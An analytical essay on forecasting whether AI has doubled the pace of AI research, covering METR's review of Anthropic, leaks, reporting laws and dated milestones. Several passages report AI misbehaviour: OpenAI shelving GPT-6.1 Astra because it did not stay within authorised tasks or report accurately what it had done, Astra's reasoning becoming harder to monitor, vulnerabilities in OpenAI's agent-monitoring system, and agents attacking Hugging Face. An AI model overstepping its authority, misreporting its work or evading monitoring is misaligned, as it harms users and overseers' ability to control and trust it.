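METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, or roughly six months of work for one person. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

thezvi quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on agents, and staff surveys of uplift. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met the team often, collected data and commented on its analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, but Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic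 automating AI development is alarming researchers* quotes METR's remark that the company "shared more information than was initially scoped for this project".

METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could therefore check Anthropic's analysis but not repeat the measurements. If Anthropic had tested its newer models under more generous conditions, their scores would have risen faster than their ability. METR did see sample tasks and what the agents spent on them, so it had some chance of noticing this.

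METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic cancelled this check before METR had reached a conclusion. The check could have helped explain the faster pace, because if Anthropic had moved compute from safety work to capabilities research, part of it would come from that shift rather than from AI.

METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. These pressures could make a reviewer gentler with Anthropic, but it is unclear whether a high or a low figure would please the company more. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives in German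 translation, METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. If METR nonetheless reports a marked acceleration, that finding deserves somewhat more trust than one that confirms its expectations.

### The benchmark estimate and its range

METR's main measurement is the slope of the AECI. The estimate is that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that benchmark progress over the past year matched that of the two years before it.

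The estimate depends partly on three models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training in July, August–September and September–October. METR knew when each model became available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. But models that one company trains within a few months may share methods and test conditions, which makes them weaker evidence than independent results.

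The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it assumed task difficulty was distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same range.

This assumption has a large effect because the newest models have nearly saturated many of Anthropic's tests. If a model's benchmark score rises from 95% to 97%, a logistic curve with a = 0.1 gives a gain of 5.3 index points, while a curve based on the normal distribution with the same slope in the middle gives 3.8. Near a score of 50%, the two curves give almost the same gain. The choice of curve therefore changes the recent growth rate much more than the earlier one, which changes the speedup because it is the ratio of the two rates.

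METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers. First, the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results. The past year would then look fast partly because the baseline was too slow, and 1.4x would be closer to the truth. Second, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores may then have risen faster than their models' abilities during the baseline period, and including them would make Anthropic's acceleration look too small.

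The public record partly supports a slow baseline. OpenAI's models held most of the records on Epoch AI's index until the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June. A company that goes from following to leading improves faster than the frontier, even if the frontier's pace hasn't changed. Part of that gain is also easier because followers can copy proven ideas. Forecasters should therefore give the 1.4x estimate more weight for a question about the industry than for one about Anthropic.

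The index also mostly measures tasks with checkable answers. METR listed this as a reason its estimate might be too high, but had evidence that AECI growth had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Outsiders can't easily test either possibility. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared benchmarks with everyday work at OpenAI and Google, but used little Anthropic data because the company had not released anything as detailed.

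### From 1.9x to "around twice"

METR also based its overall judgement on evidence it could not publish. Most of the project's staff thought that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. In the text that thezvi quotes, they said they would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3x or 3x. Some of the staff disagreed.

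METR attached no probability to that range, so a forecaster has to supply one. Suppose 1.3x and 3x are the ends of an 80% range around 2x, with errors roughly normal on a log scale.

| Claim about Anthropic's pace in October 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5x | 81% |
| Above 2x | 50% |
| Above 2.25x, which gives an AI-attributable 2x if AI causes 80% of the extra pace | 36% |
| Above 3x | 11% |

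A forecaster who relied only on METR's judgement would be about equally likely to resolve "at least 2x" as "yes" or "no", although headlines reported that the pace had doubled. The judgement is much stronger evidence for a speedup of at least 1.5x.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so the implied change in research is larger than the headline figure. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt assumes, and that third is still growing at its old rate, algorithmic research must have reached 2.5x its old rate for overall progress to reach 2x.

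Ruling out training compute as a cause does not rule out experiment compute or staff. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR's figure of roughly 80% is a subjective estimate for October 2026, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

A forecast for a whole year therefore needs a share below 80%. If AI's share of the extra pace rose steadily from 20% to 80% over the year, it averaged 50%. At a constant 1.9x, AI would then have contributed 0.45 years of the extra 0.9 years of progress. The AI-attributable speedup would be 1.45x for the year, compared with about 1.7x at the end of it.

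So far, AI has sped up research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't imply further acceleration, since research could meet no obstacles and still stay at 2x.

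### Why 12x at the desk can mean 2x for the company

The staff polls that put uplift at about 12x in October seem to contradict a pace of 2x. The formula from the first section, pace = uplift^a, reconciles them if

a = ln 2 / ln 12 ≈ 0.28.

That is about half of Greenblatt's estimate of 0.55. At 0.28, doubling everyone's output again, to 24x, would raise the pace by only 21%.

But this calculation compares quantities that don't match. The 12x is relative to working without AI, but the pace is relative to a period when staff already used it. In August 2025, near the end of that period, staff reported an uplift of about 1.5x. The formula also applies to algorithmic research, which had to move at 2.5x rather than 2x. Finally, staff reported 12x only in October, but the slope covers a year in which they reported 4x in March and about 6x with Mythos 5. The table makes these corrections one after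 another.

| Correction | Uplift relative to baseline | Pace | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12x | 2x | 0.28 |
| Staff already had 1.5x in the baseline period | 8x | 2x | 0.33 |
| Count algorithmic research only | 8x | 2.5x | 0.44 |
| Use 6x as the typical uplift for the year | 4x | 2.5x | 0.66 |

If AI caused only 80% of the extra pace, the last value falls to 0.57, close to Greenblatt's, so the polls and the benchmark slope can both be right. But so many values of *a* fit that the polls can't show whether the pace is 1.5x or 3x. If the polls are accurate and *a* is 0.66, the October uplift would already mean a pace of about 3x, which should show up in later models.

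METR had good reasons to give the polls little weight. Staff answered by adding emoji reactions to a chat message. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's objections that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

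Researchers' honest estimates of how much AI speeds up their work could still be misleading. Brinsa describes an interview in which a researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Someone who now runs twelve such experiments in the time one used to take may fairly report a 12x gain. But people probably skipped the least promising experiments first, so the extra eleven are worth less than the original one, and all twelve need compute.

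### The August risk report

METR published a companion review of the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the day the report came out. METR could read both the public and private versions of that section. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

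METR's criticism is sound. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, while METR's later benchmark interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. No available measurement is precise enough to show whether a company is above or below 2x when its estimate is that close. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined any figure from 1.2x to 1.9x. Someone who had put the chance of crossing 2x by August at 20% might have lowered it after reading the public version and raised it after reading the private one.

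In this review, METR also judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' assessment with the wording of Anthropic's policy and thought the company had apparently crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her opinion is useful for interpreting the policy, but it rests on the same assessment, so a forecaster who has already taken METR's 2x into account should not raise the forecast again.

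### The redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to thezvi, the full version METR submitted to Anthropic was about 100 pages long.

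Readers still learned more under these terms than from METR's earlier review of the February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not examine whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. In November, METR marked which conclusions depended on missing evidence.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended them on safety as well as commercial grounds, arguing that helping other developers go faster would increase the risks that worry METR. He called this a tradeoff and wrote that the company was still weighing it.

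His argument is convincing for descriptions of methods. It is less convincing for totals, because competitors would learn little about how to improve algorithmic efficiency from its growth rate. They could learn more from a breakdown by training stage, such as where to invest. Anthropic could reduce the disadvantage to outsiders by releasing the numbers after a year, which would be too late to help with short forecasts but early enough to show whether METR had interpreted them well. thezvi supports a stronger remedy, a congressional subpoena for the full version.

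### What a forecaster can conclude without the evidence

thezvi infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be true, but the hidden evidence can't have been decisive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The final judgement of 2x is close to the 1.9x from benchmarks, and the range around it remains wide.

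Some conclusions also depend more on the hidden evidence than others. Anyone can compare the benchmark slope with public models, although the scores for internal models come from Anthropic. The 80% share and the absence of bottlenecks depend much more on METR's judgement, so a forecaster should treat both as expert opinion rather than measurement.

How far METR's finding should move a forecast depends on the width of its range. The middle column below uses the same 80% range as before. It gives the probability of a 2x finding if the true pace is 2x, divided by the probability of that finding if the true pace is the one in the first column. The last column also allows for a one-in-ten chance that the assessment has a serious flaw outsiders can't see. It assumes that, whatever the true pace, a flawed assessment would find 2x half as often as a sound one would if the true pace were 2x.

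| True pace compared with 2x | Ratio if the assessment is sound | Ratio with a possible hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| 1.3x | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1.5x | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3x | 2.2 | 2.0 |

METR's finding is strong evidence against no acceleration, but only weak evidence for a 2x speedup over a 1.5x one. Distrusting the hidden evidence matters most in the first row, where the ratio is high. Even readers who trust that evidence completely would learn little from it about whether the speedup is 1.5x or 2x, because METR was unsure.

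The 1.7x figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card, METR's 1.9x, the 1.97x from the private risk report and Anthropic's declaration of 10 November all draw on Anthropic's internal data and cover much the same period. Updating the forecast separately on each would count one acceleration four times. METR's estimate mainly makes it less likely that Anthropic chose a flattering or reassuring analysis.

### Embedded evaluators

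METR's project had a fixed question and an end date. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed the more lasting arrangement of embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to it, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that METR's assessment had begun well before this pledge and was separate from it, so the assessment is not evidence that either company has kept its promise. He described the evaluators as part of Anthropic's commitment but did not name an organisation or give a start date or terms of publication.

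Embedded evaluators could make outside reviews more timely. METR's assessment of the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared 16 weeks later, by which time the company had finished training at least two more. Evaluators who already know the data could update an estimate with each new model. But if the company keeps the right to redact, forecasters would get conclusions sooner but be no better able to check them.

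News that a company has let in outside evaluators should change a speedup forecast only if their job includes measuring the pace of research. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, but their work concerned safety controls and gave no estimate of research speed. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

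### When an outside review should move a forecast

The ratios below are judgements for a forecast that research will reach twice the pace of a fixed baseline. They apply when the reviewers control their own conclusions and disclose whether redactions affected those conclusions.

| Result | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Reviewers find a pace of at least 2x, with the low end of their range above 1.5x, and the forecaster has not yet used the company's own figures | Raise: ratio of about 3, so 20% becomes 43% |
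| The same finding, after the forecaster has already counted the company's benchmark slope or its declaration | Raise slightly: ratio of about 1.5, so 20% becomes 27% |
| Reviewers at a second leading company find at least 1.7x from that company's data | Raise an industry forecast: ratio of about 2, so 20% becomes 33% |
| Reviewers with comparable access find at most 1.3x, with no long pause in training | Lower: ratio of about 0.4, so 20% becomes 9% |
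| Reviewers identify a bottleneck likely to bind before the deadline | Lower slightly: ratio of about 0.7, so 20% becomes 15% |
| Reviewers attribute less than half of the extra pace to AI | Lower an AI-attributable forecast: ratio of about 0.6, so 20% becomes 13%; leave a forecast of speedup from any cause alone |
| Staff polls quoted in a review, commentary on its public version, or the fact of redaction | Leave alone |

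The lack of a review is also usually not a reason to change the forecast. METR's review took 12 weeks from the start of work to publication and required Anthropic's consent. A company might refuse a review because its pace is high, because its pace is low, or because it does not want outsiders to see its methods. It would be more informative if a company cancelled a review already under way, especially after seeing preliminary results.

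## Leaks, insiders and unnamed sources

METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks and needed the company's consent. Leaks can come out faster and without consent, and journalists sometimes describe a model weeks before its developer announces it. Readers can rarely check such reports, so they have to judge how the source could have known and how often similar reports turn out to be wrong.

A leaked document, such as a memo or a draft announcement, preserves the exact wording, but it may describe a plan that the company later dropped. When journalists rely on unnamed sources, readers can't tell whether a source saw the data or only heard colleagues talk about it. Staff who speak under their own names risk their reputations, though former staff may have old information. Executives can see almost everything, but they choose what to hint at.

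Even a sincere insider may be reacting to public information. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about human extinction. *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, reports that he resigned days after METR's report on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had shocked him. A forecaster who had already read METR's report would have learned little more about AI's capabilities from the resignation.

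### Claude Mythos and "Spud"

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos in a public data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two security researchers found the material independently. Anthropic wrote in the draft that it had finished training the model and that the model scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The company soon confirmed that it was testing such a model with a few customers.

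Later events confirmed the leak. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and at first restricted access to it, as the draft had proposed. In June, the company released Claude Fable 5 for wider use, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

The leak was still almost useless for forecasting research speed. The draft contained no scores, and "dramatically higher" could describe a gain of four points or twelve on Epoch AI's index. The draft was also advertising copy, written to impress customers. When Anthropic later explained the jump in capability, it credited human research. Anyone who had raised their forecast because they took the leak as a sign that AI was speeding up research would have had to reverse most of the increase.

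At about the same time, journalists obtained a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he expected a very strong model, codenamed "Spud", in "a few weeks" and that "things are moving faster than many of us expected". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* repeats The Information's account of the memo. Kantrowitz (2026), in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 "Spud," AI Model Moats*, confirms that OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so Altman was right about the timing.

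Altman's remark about speed is harder to test because he didn't say what was moving faster or what people had expected. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, 1.6 points above the trend. The trend rises 14 points a year, so the gap equals about six weeks of extra progress, which is well within the usual error. Altman was explaining a reorganisation and the closure of a video app to free up computing power, which gave him a reason to sound urgent.

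### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it shelved the model because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks or told users accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

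This news justifies lowering a forecast of OpenAI's best public model at the end of October. Its implications for the pace of research are unclear, because Jain's explanation concerns the model's behaviour and gives no measure of its capability. The explanation doesn't support concluding that OpenAI had built something too capable to release, or that the company had hit an obstacle.

Even that effect was short-lived. According to Infobae, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, 18 to 48 days after the shelved model would have come out. Release dates can also slip for reasons outside a company's control, as in a June case described by Riley (2026) in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*.

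### A disputed report about how Astra reasons

Later documents sometimes confirm only part of a leak. On 1 September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Yet Mint's *AI models that don't explain themselves* notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that outside safety researchers saw less reasoning in the visible text.

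OpenAI has confirmed the reported effect but not the cause. The press described the technique as "recurrent depth", a way for a model to reason without writing out each step in human language. If that is right, some of Astra's gain may come from a one-time design change, and forecasters would have reason to credit less of it to AI-assisted research. But this inference depends on the part of the leak that OpenAI disputes, so it should barely affect a forecast.

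The report also led OpenAI to open an investigation and fire three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing information about model designs to an outsider. The company said they had broken rules on sensitive information, but all three denied sharing secrets. One of them told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, fewer well-informed people will speak, and forecasters can infer even less than before from a lack of leaks from OpenAI.

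### Models that staff consider too powerful to release

The largest report of 2026 based on unnamed sources appeared on 24 November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Some sources doubted that the companies could ever release these models safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

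With that many sources, the story is unlikely to be invented. It could still misrepresent what most staff think, because worried people have more reason to call a journalist. If the two companies employ 5,000 people in total, 30 sources make up 0.6% of the staff, and some of Mills's sources work elsewhere. Many of the sources may also have heard about the same test from the same few colleagues.

METR's findings support part of the story, but METR's 1.9x estimate, reported by The Indian Express, already included Anthropic's three unreleased models. If Mills's sources meant those models, a forecaster who has used the estimate has already counted them. If the sources meant newer models, the phrase "far more powerful" doesn't show whether the pace has changed.

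The companies' replies may be more useful. Neither company denied having such models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. These statements are reasons to expect slightly slower progress before a near deadline. If the companies keep their best models to themselves, a forecast judged on public models could resolve as "no" even if research inside the companies had doubled in pace.

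### The discount for a doubtful source

Suppose a certain kind of internal result has a 60% chance of appearing if the pace of research is going to double and a 10% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who saw the result directly would use a likelihood ratio of 6. Now suppose that 30% of press reports about such results are noise (rumours, misunderstandings or inventions), and that noise produces a positive report half the time whatever the truth. The ratio becomes

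(0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.57/0.22 ≈ 2.6.

| Share of reports that are noise | Likelihood ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 60% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 51% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 39% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 26% |

Noise weakens strong signals the most. A result that always appears if a doubling is coming, and never appears otherwise, would settle the question if seen directly. When a source with 30% noise reports it, the likelihood ratio is only 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, which raises a 20% forecast to 59%. Dramatic claims from an unreliable source therefore can't justify near-certainty.

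The ratio also depends on how often noise produces that particular claim. If noise produced a positive report 10% of the time instead of half, the ratio would be 4.5. Vague claims about astonishing unreleased models circulate constantly, but few people would invent a specific, dull figure such as the share of compute a team uses on failed runs.

If the company later confirms the report, the forecaster should multiply the original odds by 6 instead of 2.6. Multiplying by both numbers would count the same result twice. If the forecaster has already multiplied by 2.6, the confirmation raises the odds by a further factor of 6/2.6, or about 2.3.

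### How true leaks mislead

Accurate leaks can mislead because people choose what to leak. Suppose a company tracks 20 internal measures, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking spectacular in a given month by luck alone. At least one will look spectacular in 64% of months even if research hasn't sped up. When someone leaks only the best-looking number each month, a spectacular leak is at most about 1.6 times as likely if research has sped up as if it hasn't.

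Readers can also mistake a target for a result. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The claim about the intern concerns something OpenAI had already measured, while the 2028 date is a plan, which a company might announce whether or not it was likely to meet it. Accounts from former staff call for similar caution. HeadTopics' *耳を疑った……元OpenAI”中の人“が暴露する「AI競争」の裏側* summarises an account by Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, of how self-improving AI went from a feared technology to the company's central goal. An insider would know about that change, but it is evidence of how hard OpenAI is pursuing self-improving AI, not of how much its research has sped up.

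Figures often lose their definitions on the way to the public, even when the original is official. Kahn's article includes the summary that OpenAI's agents now do three days' work for every day a human researcher does, but OpenAI had measured the agents' running time, which includes failed attempts. If an official figure can change its meaning between a blog post and a news summary, one that a source remembers from a meeting is likely to be distorted more. In another leaked memo about Spud, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer promises that those products will become "significantly better" but gives no figure, measure or baseline.

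Repetition can make one leak look like several. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds commentary to Mills's story but no new sources on the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two drafts that differed only in the model's name, "Mythos" in one and "Capybara" in the other. A reader who saw them separately might have counted two new models.

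The absence of leaks is only weak evidence against a speedup, because most internal data never leaks. Suppose that the result that appears with 60% probability before a doubling and 10% otherwise reaches the press one time in 20. The chance of a genuine leak is then 3% if the doubling is coming and 0.5% if it isn't. Hearing nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.995, which lowers a 20% forecast only to 19.6%.

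### Whistleblowing and reporting laws

Governments could make leaks less important by requiring companies to report and by protecting staff who speak to officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does some of this for models that companies use only internally. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The public doesn't see the summaries, and the law requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others.

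SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. An employee who knows only that research has doubled in pace may have nothing to report under it, because speed alone isn't a breach or a specific danger.

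New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law, including on internal use, and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so staff have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report illegal or dangerous conduct to supervisors and public bodies.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But they don't have to send the AI Office a full report on a model until they put it on the European market, so they may not have to report on one they keep inside the company. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about such risks, and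 to tell staff each year how to contact the AI Office.

None of the three requires a company to publish how fast its research is moving. OpenAI argued in November that the law should require laboratories to track and publicly report indicators of AI-driven self-improvement. A useful rule would set fixed definitions and cover unreleased models. If companies reported every quarter, one month after the quarter ended, the newest data would be between one and four months old. Leaks would still be somewhat useful to forecasters, but they could soon compare each one with an official figure.

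Companies can also give outsiders access voluntarily. Mint reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, although employees may not share model designs with them. Such access could reveal figures on the pace of research, but it would not have settled the dispute over how Astra reasons.

### Waiting for confirmation

A forecaster who ignores leaks will often be months behind. One of the Anthropic models in METR's November report had finished training in July, so a forecast with an October deadline would have expired before outsiders learned of the model from an official source. On this view, an early leak is more useful than a later official report, even if the leak is less reliable.

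The objection is a good reason to read leaks, but it doesn't justify large updates. A forecaster can make a small change when a report appears and revise it as evidence arrives. With 30% noise, the report in the worked example raises a 20% forecast to 39%. Suppose companies confirm 80% of true reports within three months and never confirm noise. If the company confirms the report, the forecast rises to 60%. If three months pass without confirmation, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.4 and the forecast to 26%.

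This works only if the forecaster writes down which report caused the change and when to review it. People forget why they raised a forecast, and the increase can outlast the rumour. Many reports are never clearly confirmed or denied, as with Astra's design, so the forecaster should review the change on the set date even if there is no news.

### When unofficial reports should change a forecast

The ratios below are judgements for a forecast that the pace of research will double. They apply if the forecaster has not already counted the same information from an official source.

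| Report | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A leaked document gives a pace of at least 2x with its definition, baseline and date, and the company confirms that it is genuine | Raise: ratio of about 2.5, so 20% becomes 38% |
| The same document without confirmation | Raise slightly: ratio of about 1.5, so 20% becomes 27%; undo most of the change after three months if nothing supports it |
| Many unnamed staff at two or more companies describe a large jump in unreleased models, without figures | Raise very slightly: ratio of about 1.2, so 20% becomes 23% |
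| Several named people with direct access to the data independently describe a bottleneck that has slowed research | Lower slightly: ratio of about 0.7, so 20% becomes 15% |
| A company confirms a report that it has delayed training a major model past the deadline | Lower a forecast of that company's pace; leave a forecast of uplift alone |
| A shelved release, a leaked target, an executive's hint, a second article based on the same sources, or silence | Leave alone |

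## Dated milestones and how forecasters revised

With a dated milestone, somebody names an event and a date in advance, and everyone can check later whether the event happened by then. Forecasters usually interpret a leak or a staff poll after seeing it, when they may already favour one reading.

A milestone is most useful for forecasting research speedup if it falls due well before the forecast's deadline, someone other than the forecaster judges it, and missing it would count against the forecast. Suppose AI would reach a milestone on time with 95% probability if research is about to double in pace and 60% if it isn't. Reaching the milestone would then raise a 20% forecast of doubling to 28% (a likelihood ratio of about 1.6), and missing it would lower the forecast to 3% (a ratio of 1/8).

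### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company's *Research acceleration* defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. The announcement came at a useful time for forecasters, 18 months before OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements itself.

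OpenAI's published figures don't settle whether it met the milestone. In October, its agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. If the curve fitted to the October figures holds for longer tasks, they would succeed at about 20% of those that take two and a half working days. A judge who required a 50% success rate would have said that OpenAI missed the milestone, but one who allowed people to step in and rescue the work might have agreed with the company.

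OpenAI would probably have declared success whether or not research was about to speed up. If the probability of a declaration was 90% with a speedup coming and 75% without one, the declaration has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises a 20% forecast to 23%. If OpenAI had instead admitted missing the date, the ratio would have been 0.4 and the same forecast would have fallen to 9%.

OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher comes too late to help with most forecasts of a doubling, since a company with such a system should already have passed 2x. It is more useful for forecasts of much larger speedups. OpenAI also set an intermediate milestone. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had not, and he gave its prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

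### The speedups in the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional company month by month and gives a "progress multiplier" for its research. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments but leaves out growth in training compute. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of past AI progress to algorithms. The last column below adds the other half, assuming its pace does not change.

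| Date in the scenario | Multiplier for algorithms | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| End of 2026 | About 2x | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | 3x | 2x |
| March 2027 | 4x | 2.5x |
| Mid-2027 | 10x | 5.5x |

The last multiplier comes from a forum summary of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland round the overall pace for March 2027 down to roughly 2x.

The two multipliers for 2026 come early enough to test a forecast of a doubling in 2027. But outsiders can't observe them, because nobody can watch the same company do the same research without AI. The scenario's benchmark predictions are much easier to check. Its forecast for mid-2025 was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best model reached 74.5%, a clear miss but only weak evidence about the pace of research.

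Missing the dates in the AI 2027 scenario was never strong evidence against its authors' views. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline resembled lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was a year later, and 2027 was only the year the authors considered most likely. They also thought progress after 2026 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described.

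### How the authors graded their scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. The combined figure was about 65% of the predicted pace, but it depends on the weights. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%.

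Uplift scored especially low, at 17%. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the score mostly reflected a revised estimate of the level of uplift, rather than its growth. The scenario came out before METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. After the trial, the AI Futures Project put uplift in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for early 2025.

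An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A forecaster expects uplift to rise from 1.2x to 1.5x, but it actually rises from 1.0x to 1.25x. Uplift has made 17% of the expected progress if measured from the assumed starting point, and 83% if measured from the true one. The 17% figure justifies lowering the estimate of current uplift, but it is weak evidence that growth will be slow.

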